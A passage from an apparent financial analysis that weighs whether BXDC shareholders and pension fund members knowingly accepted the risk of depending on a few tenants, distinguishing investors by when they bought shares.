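Defenders can reply that BXDC's shareholders chose this risk and receive a dividend for taking it. BXDC warned them in its filing about depending on a few tenants, and they can sell their shares on any trading day. This argument is stronger for those who bought after 16 November 2026, when BXDC announced the location of the buildings and the length of the leases. Those who bought in May knew only Blackstone's strategy, and by early November selling would have meant a loss of about 23%. Members of a pension fund that owns BXDC shares or lends to the joint ventures have even less choice, since the fund's managers decide for them.
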